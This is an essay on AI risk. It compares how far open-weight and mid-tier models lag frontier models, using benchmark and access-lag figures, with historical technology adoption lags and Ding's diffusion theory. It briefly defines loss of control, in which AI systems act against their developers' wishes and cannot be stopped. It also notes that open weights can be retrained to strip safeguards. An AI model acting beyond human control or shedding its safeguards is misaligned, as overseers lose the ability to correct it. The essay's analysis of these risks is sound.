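# AI risk: the spread of mid-tier models compared with leadership at the frontier

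## What is being compared, and how far other models trail the frontier

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies offer models that differ widely in ability, price and openness. A *frontier model* is one of the few most capable models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. A *mid-tier model* is months to a few years behind the best of its day, and is cheap to use or free to download. Analysts disagree about whether the danger and strategic importance of AI depend on who has the most capable model or on how widely people use cheaper, slightly older ones.

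Governments have to take a side on this, if only through their budgets. If the lead matters most, a government can concentrate on a few laboratories by inspecting them, helping them guard their models against theft, and limiting rivals' access to *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI. American export rules on AI chips and laws that attach duties to very large training runs both follow this reasoning. If the spread matters most, the money is better spent on adoption at home and on defences against models that anyone can get. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) says that the United States has bet on leadership through frontier models, and that this strategy may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

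### Three outcomes

People who argue about frontier leadership and the spread of mid-tier models often have different outcomes in mind: national power, large-scale harm by malicious users, or loss of control over AI.

National power is a country's economic and military strength relative to other countries. A model adds to it only when firms, agencies and armies use the model, so price and availability matter as well as ability. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an AI investor expects open models to handle 95% of business queries eventually, with the remaining 5% perhaps going to the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the software maker Mozilla, says in the same article that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. The investor's forecast counts queries,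 and a share of queries would be a poor guide to power if the last 5% included new weapons or drugs.

Ill-intentioned users, such as criminals, terrorists or hostile states, could cause large-scale harm by using a model to, for example, break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. They need access to a model that is good enough for the attack. Progress at the frontier determines when such a model first exists, and the spread of models determines how many attackers can get one.

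Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' or society's wishes and nobody can reliably stop them. Even an unreleased model that a laboratory runs only for its own research could cause it. It is therefore natural to look for it first in the most capable systems, although other developers, perhaps less careful ones, reach the same ability later.

Evidence about one outcome often has no bearing on another. For example, Krikorian's price comparison matters a lot to a ministry of industry but hardly at all to someone worried about what an unreleased research model might do inside a laboratory.

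### Open weights, and two kinds of delay

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its output, anyone can download, run and modify. Once the model is released, its developer cannot take it back, see what people do with it, or stop them from retraining it to remove its safeguards. The standard definition of open-source AI also requires an account of the training data, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found was missing from all sixteen notable open releases it checked.

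Publishing a model's weights also lets other organisations run it on their own machines, so it can spread well beyond what the developer could serve. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its compute (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

Open-weight and mid-tier models overlap only in part. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini is mid-tier because it is cheap and some way behind the best models, but customers can reach it only through a company's servers. Anyone may download the strongest open-weight model of late 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, and needs data-centre machines to run.

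*Access lag* is the time between a capability appearing in a frontier model and appearing in a model that anyone can obtain. *Adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its first real use in a given country or industry, and *intensity of use* is how much people use it after that. Access lag in AI is months long, while adoption lags for earlier technologies lasted years and often decades. A manufacturer can download a new model on the day of its release and still need years to reorganise its work around it, so adoption lag bears most directly on national power. Access lag bears most directly on misuse, because a lone hacker can use a model without going through procurement or retraining a workforce.

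### Counting the months

The simplest way to measure access lag is to take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests, find the first day a closed model reached that score, and count the days in between. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

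The lag depends on the day it is measured. It grows by a day each day and drops when a strong open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model came out over the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

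Paying customers wait less time for a model than people who want its weights. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot opened paid access on 23 October, at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and released the weights twelve days later. By Raschka's dates, paid access opened 52 days after Fable 5.1 was released.

The research group Epoch AI compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It treats models as tied when the difference between their scores is not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, at 125, counted as having caught up with GPT-4, at 126, after about 14 months. In *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (October 2025), Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged the state of the art by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence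 interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Epoch AI, May 2026) reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It drew random resamples of its benchmark scores, recomputed the index for each, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. The average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher.

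The gap in index points supports the longer figure. Over the same five months, the best open-weight model averaged 8 points below the best closed one. Epoch AI has separately found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the frontier takes nearly seven months to rise 8 points.

It is unclear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch's average lag was three months in 2025 and four in 2026, but the two averages cover periods of very different length, Epoch changed its procedure between them, and the newer figure falls within the older one's confidence interval. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, shows the gap narrowing from a peak of nearly ten months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026.

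Definitions account for some of the disagreement. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a closed model reached its score, while Epoch measures it from the last day the frontier was no better. If an open-weight model exactly equals the best closed model, which has been on sale for ten weeks, it is ten weeks behind by Raschka's rule and level by Epoch's. Something close to this happened in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, while Epoch rated it on par with the best closed model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

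A lag in months can also be expressed as a difference in capability. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla fitted METR's data and found that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as the best open-weight models can. If the best closed model manages twelve-hour tasks, the best open-weight model manages tasks of about seven hours.

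### Tests that developers have not seen

All these indexes rely on public benchmarks, whose questions developers can study. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may be too low as a result, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones.

The clearest case is DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released in April 2026. The developer's results show it performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts its lag at 2.2 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body that tests AI models, found that the model performed much like GPT-5, released in August 2025, and put the lag at about eight months.

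CAISI used a method from educational testing, treating each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. It gave model *i* an ability θᵢ and task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumed that the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about twelve times as high.

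Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks used questions that developers had not been able to study. The model's weakness shows up there, as these scores from CAISI make plain:

| Benchmark | Held out from developers | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | No | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | No | 100% | 92% | 97% |
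| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | No | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |

On the public tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores within five points of Claude Opus 4.6 and beats it in mathematics. On the held-out tests, it scores sixteen or seventeen points lower. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before it had any results. It also ran the model on its own rented hardware and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. A faulty setup is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lower held-out scores.

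Other specialised tests also give lags longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the open-weight lag at about seven months on its benchmark of 60 photographs of furniture assembly. In hacking, Barry found a lag of 6–7 months in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Two to four months looks like a fair estimate for scores on well-known tests, and six to eight months a better one for tasks that developers have not specifically prepared their models for.

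### Models that nobody outside can use

Every figure so far measures the lag from the day a closed model goes on sale. But a frontier model counts as one from the day it exists, and laboratories do not release every model they have. Epoch AI gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons for holding models back, and its index leaves out models with too few public scores. Its data list one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician of May 2026, which has no index score. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

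The true access lag is therefore the measured lag plus the time the developer kept the capability to itself. If a developer finishes a model in January and starts selling it in March, and an open-weight model matches it in June, the measured lag is three months and the true lag is five. Outsiders rarely know how long a developer had a capability before releasing it, so published figures are best read as minimums.

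The months before a model's release matter differently for each outcome. For misuse, they can lengthen the *preparation window*, the time defenders have between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its general availability, provided the laboratory tells defenders what is coming. For loss of control, the model is already running during those months, and few people outside the laboratory know what it can do. Comparisons between countries are even less certain because Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, so the gap between the best American and Chinese systems could be longer or shorter than the gap between their products.

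### What fits on a home computer

Anyone using an open-weight model that needs a data centre still depends on the data centre's owner, and a hosting company can refuse a customer or keep records. A model that runs on a personal computer removes that check too. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025) examines how far such models trail the frontier.

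It first worked out the largest model that fits on one top gaming graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The card has 29.8 gibibytes (GiB, slightly more than a gigabyte each) of memory. With the weights compressed to about 0.54 bytes per parameter, a model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 20 GiB. Working memory for a text of about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) takes another 6.6 GiB, and overhead takes about 2 GiB. The limit is therefore roughly 40 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is seventy times that size.

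Epoch then fitted one trend line to the best models under the ceiling and another to the best models of any size, and averaged the distance between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The small models were also improving faster on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the frontier.

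These numbers probably make the small models look better than they are. Epoch AI points out that their developers are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, and the memory calculation assumes short texts. Models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which raises the working memory to about 15 GiB and, by the same calculation, leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Still, a lag of about a year is short compared with the time most institutions take to prepare.

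### Many weak users or a few strong ones

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the lead and the spread trade off in the case of misuse. Suppose that

*expected successful attacks = number of users × hostile share × chance of success*

where the hostile share is the fraction of users who want to attack someone, and the chance of success is the probability that one such user, trying once, succeeds with the model's help.

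Suppose 1% of users are hostile. If a laboratory gives a frontier model to 10 users, and a hostile user succeeds with it half the time, the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05. If a mid-tier model reaches 100,000 users, and a hostile user succeeds with it one time in a thousand, the expected number is 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1. The mid-tier model leads to twenty times as many expected successful attacks, although a hostile user is 500 times less likely to succeed with it. The expected numbers would be equal if the mid-tier model had 5,000 users.

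Now suppose that the attack needs an ability the mid-tier model lacks altogether. The expected number of successful attacks using that model is zero, whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. The risk of such an attack then depends on who holds the frontier model.

The formula counts attacks without considering how much damage each one does. If the frontier model's attacks did a hundred times the damage, the comparison would reverse, with 5 units of expected harm from the frontier model against 1 from the other. The formula also assumes that 1% of users in both groups are hostile. That share should be lower for a laboratory that vets ten customers, and it may be higher for a model that keeps no records, since people with something to hide have reason to prefer it.

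People who disagree about misuse mostly dispute the chance that an attack succeeds, and whether that chance shrinks gradually as models get weaker or drops to zero below some level of ability. The answer may well differ between breaking into a company's network and making a pathogen. Where such a level exists, the chance stays at zero only until widely available models reach it. With an access lag of six months, an attack that only a frontier model could support in January is possible by July for anyone with a good open-weight model, and its chance of success then depends on what defenders did in between.

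## How long past technologies took to spread

Economists have estimated adoption lags for ships, telephones, computers and more than twenty other technologies, and most of the lags lasted decades. If AI follows the same pattern, a country's power will depend much more on how quickly and thoroughly its economy adopts AI than on a lead of a few months in inventing it. This idea is the basis of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's theory of how great powers rise.

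### Counting adopters

The oldest method tracks the share of potential users who have taken up a technology. If *M* firms could use a new machine and *mₜ* of them have bought one by year *t*, the share is *Yₜ = mₜ / M*. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches plotted the share of American corn land under hybrid seed and found that it rose in an S shape, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its limit. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

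*Yₜ = δ₁ / (1 + e^−(δ₂ + δ₃t))*

Here δ₁ is the final share of adopters, δ₃ sets the speed of adoption, and δ₂ shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption reaches half its final level at *t* = −δ₂/δ₃, where the curve is steepest. If everyone eventually adopts (δ₁ = 1), δ₂ = −4 and δ₃ = 0.4, with *t* in years, then 2% have adopted at the start, 12% after five years, 50% after ten, 88% after fifteen and 98% after twenty.

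*Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) reviews several explanations for why adoption follows an S-shaped curve. In one, people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so adoption speeds up as the number of users grows and slows when few non-users remain. In another, firms differ in what they would gain from the technology or pay for it, and each adopts it when it becomes worthwhile.

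This method misses how much adopters use a technology, because it counts a firm as an adopter whether one of its workers uses the technology or all of them do. Comin and Mestieri cite a study of cotton mills around 1910, in which differences in how intensively mills used their spindles and looms accounted for most of the difference in productivity between countries. The same problem arises with payment cards. Card payments per person equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of payments each holder makes, and the S-curve describes only the share.

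The S-curve often fits poorly when economists measure a technology's total use. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found this in data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. Comin and Mestieri report a later test of the logistic function on 3,921 technology-country pairs. It described the data poorly in 2,084 of them (53%), most commonly because it assumes a fixed ceiling, δ₁, while the use of technologies such as cars, personal computers and cash machines kept growing.

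### How many years behind the United States

A simpler measure, the *usage lag*, does not require fitting a curve. It is the number of years since the United States last had the level of use that another country has now. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. In 2002, Spain had about as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

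*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), gives the example of Vietnam, which in 1994 reached the level of personal computers that the United States had in 1980, a usage lag of 14 years. The text describes this level as computers per person, but the chart shows computers relative to GDP, a much easier measure for a poor country to match. A country with a twentieth of American income per person and the same number of computers per dollar of GDP has only a twentieth as many computers per person as the United States.

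The 14-year lag also doesn't measure differences in quality. A computer sold in Hanoi in 1994 was far better than one sold in Boston in 1980, because late adopters skip the early versions.

A usage lag can come from a late start, light use, or both. Vietnam could have ended up 14 years behind because its first computers arrived late, or because they arrived early but few people bought them. To tell these apart, economists need to estimate when each country started using the technology.

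### Inferring a start date from the shape of a curve

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated the start date from the way total use grew afterwards. They treat a technology as a stream of versions, each a little more productive than the last. When a country has only a few versions, each new one adds a lot, and later ones add less. Use therefore climbs steeply just after adoption and then settles into a steady trend. In simplified form, their equation is:

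*log(use) = a + log(GDP) + bt + c × ln(t − T) − d × log(GDP per person)*

*T* is the year of adoption, and the adoption lag is *T* minus the year of invention. The term *a* represents everything that raises or lowers a country's use of the technology at all dates. GDP accounts for demand, and GDP per person is a proxy for wages. Higher wages make the technology's products more expensive.

The start date, *T*, can be estimated from the term ln(*t* − *T*). This term grows by about 1/(*t* − *T*) a year, which is 0.2 five years after adoption and 0.02 fifty years after. If two countries are otherwise alike, the one whose curve is still bending more sharply must have started later. Comin and Hobijn first fitted the equation to the United States, whose data they trusted most. They then kept the American values of *b*, *c* and *d* and found the *a* and *T* that best fitted each of the other countries.

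The 2008 draft of Comin and Hobijn's article estimates when countries adopted steam and motor ships. The tonnage of merchant fleets implies adoption in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria, or 25, 80, 113 and 171 years after the first American steamboat patent in 1788. These dates come from the equation, and a steamship may well have docked in each country earlier. Japan's date is the least reliable, because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet and the equation cannot account for that.

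The published article covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and reports an average adoption lag of 45 years. That average is a poor guide to any one technology. In the draft, where the average was 47 years, the standard deviation was 39 years, and differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, compared with 18% for differences between countries. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 combinations of technology and country but kept 836, dropping those where the estimate was too imprecise or put adoption more than ten years before the invention.

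Newer technologies have spread faster. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology appeared. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

Comin and Hobijn also estimated how much adoption lags reduce income. In their model, a country that adopts late stays the same number of years behind the best version, and each year behind lowers income per person by about 2%. A country ten years further behind than the United States would be about 18% poorer. They estimate that lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries. Japan's catch-up after 1867 and the rapid growth of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan after 1960 both coincided with much shorter lags. However, a country that grows quickly for other reasons can also afford new technology sooner.

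### Earlier arrival, lighter use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, applied a similar method to 25 technologies and 139 countries. They estimated both how long each technology took to reach a country and how intensively it was used there. They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although these include Japan, with the rest.

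The gap between Western and other countries narrowed in how soon new technologies arrived but widened in how intensively they were used. By the fitted trend, a technology from 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For a technology from 1970, the figures are about 12 and 16 years. After allowing for differences in income, the trend puts use outside the West at 55% of the Western level for a technology from 1820 and about 26% for one from 1970.

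Average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times that of the others in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of when technologies arrived and how much countries used them into a model of economic growth, the model reproduced about three quarters of that widening. Late arrival explains much of the widening in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, inventions reached poor countries sooner, but those countries still fell further behind, mainly because they used the same inventions less.

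Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. Their average adoption lag is 41 years. They report a fall from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000, and put intensity of use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. These are some of their estimates by technology:

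| Technology | Starting date | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
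| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The figure of 15 years does not match these estimates. The only technologies in the sample from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. The average lag for all technologies from 1950 onwards, weighted by the number of countries, is about 17 years, so the 15 probably describes that whole group. The 53% is probably too high for developing economies, because it appears to average over all countries, including the advanced ones. When Fink and colleagues compare the two groups directly, they get 44%.

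Part of the fall in lags comes from the choice of starting dates. The lag for solar power starts with a laboratory cell at Bell Labs and the lag for electric cars with a General Motors prototype, but the lags for 3G and 4G start on the day a network opened to the public. A prototype can take decades to become a product, whereas a commercial service is ready for other countries to copy. Recent technologies are also too new to show long lags. The data end in 2023, so no country can have a 4G lag above 14 years, and the average leaves out countries that have not started using it. Neither problem explains the steady decline that Comin and Hobijn found among older technologies.

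Fink and colleagues also find that the gap in intensity, after widening for two centuries, has begun to close. Their evidence is the number of people living within reach of 2G, 3G and 4G networks, which measures coverage more than use. The gap is still wide for 5G. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), 12% of Africans had access to it in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

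### Why electric factories took forty years

These estimates show how long countries waited, but not why. The best-known explanation comes from the Stanford economist Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. At the time, American firms had spent heavily on computers with little visible gain in productivity. David compared this with the dynamo, the generator that made electric power practical. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, cites David's figure that only 3% of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century, although the light bulb dates from 1879. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, and took about two more decades to reach half.

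A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand along the shaft, and those that used the most power had to stand near the engine. Factories had several storeys to keep the shafts short. The whole system turned even when only a few machines were working.

At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work as it was. Next came smaller motors, each driving a group of machines. Finally, engineers put a motor on every machine, which made the shafts unnecessary. Factories could then be lighter, single-storey buildings, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and one machine could stop without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates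 the whole change to between 1880 and 1930. Electric drive saved energy, but Devine thinks the greater output from the same labour and capital mattered more.

David gives several reasons for the long delay. An owner whose steam-driven factory still worked had little reason to scrap it, so electric drive advanced fastest in growing industries that were putting up new buildings. Electricity was expensive until large power stations brought the price down. Architects, engineers and managers also had to learn how to design and run a factory without shafts. American manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, when all this was in place.

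Electricity and AI are both *general-purpose technologies*, meaning they keep improving, are useful in most industries, and need further inventions around them. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves its procedures alone is much like a mill owner who connected an electric motor to the old drive shaft. To gain more, the firm may have to decide which records the model can read, who checks its work, and who is responsible for its mistakes, and switching to a better model does not settle these questions.

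### What the historical figures can say about AI

Some of the obstacles that slowed electricity's spread do not apply to software. WIPO notes that language models spread quickly because they use the existing internet, whereas electric cars need charging stations. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had users in virtually every country within days. Fink and colleagues report that the United States supplied more than 70% of generative AI traffic at launch, about 25% a month later and about 20% after that. Firms can also change models much more cheaply than a factory could change its source of power. AI does need new chips, data centres and power supply, but a cloud provider can build this infrastructure in one country and serve customers in another.

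Measured by first use, the adoption lag for chatbots was close to zero, but intensity of use still varies. A fast start doesn't guarantee heavy use. The internet took only 6 years on average to arrive, but its intensity is only 44%. Having some users in nearly every country is weak evidence of how much AI adds to each economy, which depends on how many people use it and for what kind of work.

The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and chatbots took more than five years from then to reach the public. If the count starts at ChatGPT's release, the lag was a matter of days. Fink and colleagues' method allows either starting point, as their dates for electric cars and 4G show.

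Comin and Hobijn's estimate that each year of lag costs a country 2% of its income gives a rough idea of what a lead at the frontier is worth. At that rate, a country that always used models six months older than the best would lose about 1%, which is small compared with the effect of using AI half as much as a rival does. But the estimate is based on technology raising productivity by 1.4% a year, the post-war American rate. If AI raised that rate tenfold, the same six months would cost about 10%. People who care most about the lead usually expect growth closer to this faster rate, so the historical figure cannot settle the argument with them.

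The historical sample leaves out technologies that failed to spread, such as supersonic airliners, which most countries never flew. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies that rich and poor countries had both widely adopted, and they assume that these represent all the inventions of their time. For new inventions in general, the true average delay must be longer than 41 or 45 years, because some never arrive. This matters little for chatbots, which already had hundreds of millions of users in 2023. It matters more for uses that firms are still trying out, such as AI agents that run a company's accounts without supervision, since some of these may never spread.

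Historical lags are much less informative about misuse than about national power. They describe countries and industries, which had to build networks, train workers and replace equipment. A lone hacker with a downloaded model does not have to do any of that. A criminal group that needs a trained team or a laboratory is more like a factory, but it is much smaller and can reorganise faster.

The decades that past technologies took to spread are a better guide to how fast defenders will adopt AI than to how fast attackers will. A hospital that wants to use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems has to get a budget approved, test each repair on machines that patients depend on, and replace equipment too old to repair. If a dangerous hacking ability reaches open-weight models in six months and the hospital needs three years to close the gaps, attackers have two and a half years to exploit them.

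## The United States and Britain, 1870–1914: invention compared with adoption

Between 1870 and 1914, the United States overtook Britain in productivity, but Germany did not, even though it dominated some of the most advanced industries of the time. Jeffrey Ding thinks the United States pulled ahead because it used new technology in more of its economy than any rival did. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021) compares this explanation with an older one across three industrial revolutions. Ding developed his explanation in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

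### Two theories and three predictions

According to the older explanation, *leading-sector theory*, a technological breakthrough creates a few new, fast-growing industries. The country that dominates them earns monopoly profits because no other country can make the same goods as well. A government that believes this will pay for frontier research and try to stop discoveries from leaking abroad.

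Under Ding's alternative, *diffusion theory*, the country that spreads a general-purpose technology such as electricity most widely pulls ahead, even if another country invented it.

The theories differ on when the gains arrive, in which phase a country needs to be ahead, and how broad the growth is. If leading-sector theory is right, the gains come early, while the industry is new and profits are high. The rising country leads in invention and first production, and a few industries account for most of its growth. If diffusion theory is right, the gains take decades to arrive, the rising country leads in everyday use, and productivity rises in many industries at once.

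A country that led in both invention and adoption fits either theory, so the argument depends heavily on countries that led in one and lagged in the other, such as Germany before 1914 and Japan in the 1980s.

### Machine tools, dyes and electricity

American workshops of the mid-nineteenth century became famous for *interchangeable manufacture*, making parts so uniform that each would fit any copy of the product without hand filing. This depended on machine tools, the powered lathes and milling machines that cut metal to shape. Ding counts interchangeable manufacture as a general-purpose technology because makers of guns, sewing machines, farm equipment and bicycles could all use these tools.

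By Ding's figures, the number of machine-tool users in the United States rose from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910, a nearly sixteenfold increase while the population roughly quadrupled. This slow, steady growth fits diffusion theory's prediction about timing.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of the book, adds electricity, industrial chemistry and the internal combustion engine to the technologies that Ding thinks transformed the American economy. Electricity came too late to explain why the United States overtook Britain, because electric motors still drove very little American factory machinery at the time.

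Germany is the main evidence on whether countries gain more from inventing technologies or from adopting them widely. In 1913 it made over 85% of the world's synthetic dyes, a near-monopoly in a science-based industry, yet it had not overtaken Britain in productivity. The United States did not dominate dyes, but it was far ahead of Germany in using electricity, producing more than twice as much per head in 1912. Electricity output is an imperfect measure of adoption, since it also depends on incomes and the cost of power.

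Dyes were a small industry, and a defender of leading-sector theory could reasonably choose a different one. The United States made more steel than Britain by 1890 and far more cars than any other country by 1914, so its rise also fits the theory if steel and cars were the leading sectors. Scholars disagree on which sectors led, and Ding's thesis includes a table of their conflicting lists.

How badly Germany did also depends on the measure. According to *The Anglo-German Productivity Puzzle, 1895-1935*, German manufacturing was clearly more productive than Britain's on the eve of the First World War, but the German economy as a whole trailed. This fits Ding's point about breadth, but it also means that Germany gained more from its industrial strength than a monopoly in dyes.

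Rapid adoption may not have been enough either. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Lagging productivity in German manufacturing in the early 20th century* (2016) describes a study in which Marcel Timmer, Joost Veenstra and Pieter Woltjer asked why German factories produced less per worker than American ones, despite anecdotal evidence that Germany adopted new technologies quickly.

### Engineers, wages and raw materials

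Ding attributes faster adoption of technology in some countries to their *skill infrastructure*, the schools and training that give large numbers of people the engineering knowledge a technology requires. In the late nineteenth century, ordinary mechanical engineers who could choose machines and lay out a workshop were in short supply. The United States trained many of them, partly in colleges that states founded under the Morrill Act of 1862, which gave the states federal land to fund teaching in agriculture and mechanical subjects. Germany's scientific education was excellent, but Ding argues that a wide supply of competent engineers did more for productivity than a small number of brilliant chemists.

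A rival explanation is that manufacturers in the two countries faced different costs. *Labor Productivity in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Broadberry and Irwin, 2004) reviews a long debate about why American factories used so much machinery. In one account, the United States had abundant land and raw materials but few skilled craftsmen, so its manufacturers used machines that saved skilled labour but consumed a lot of material. Britain had plenty of craftsmen and fewer natural resources, so its firms kept making customised goods with more flexible methods. British firms may have understood the American system well but found it unprofitable.

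Both explanations can be partly true. A factory that replaces fifty craftsmen with machines still needs engineers to plan the work. But if wages and raw materials were the main cause, Britain could not have caught up just by training more engineers, and education matters less than Ding believes.

### Where the American gain came from

Ding's choice of machine tools faces a harder problem, which is that American manufacturing was far ahead of British manufacturing before most of those tools were in use. Broadberry and Irwin started from a comparison of output per worker in about 1910 and worked backwards to 1840, using each country's records of output and employment. These are some of their results, with the British level set at 100 in every year:

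| US output per worker (UK = 100) | c. 1840 | c. 1870 | c. 1890 | c. 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 78 | 92 | 97 | 109 |
| Manufacturing | 239 | 183 | 194 | 202 |
| Services | 85 | 77 | 104 | 119 |
| Whole economy | 94 | 94 | 100 | 125 |

The American lead over Britain in manufacturing was smaller in 1910 than in 1840. Between 1870 and 1910, as the United States overtook Britain, its relative position improved by about a tenth in manufacturing and by more than half in services. Looking at a longer period, Broadberry (1998), in *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?*, similarly concluded that both countries did so largely by moving people out of farming and improving their services.

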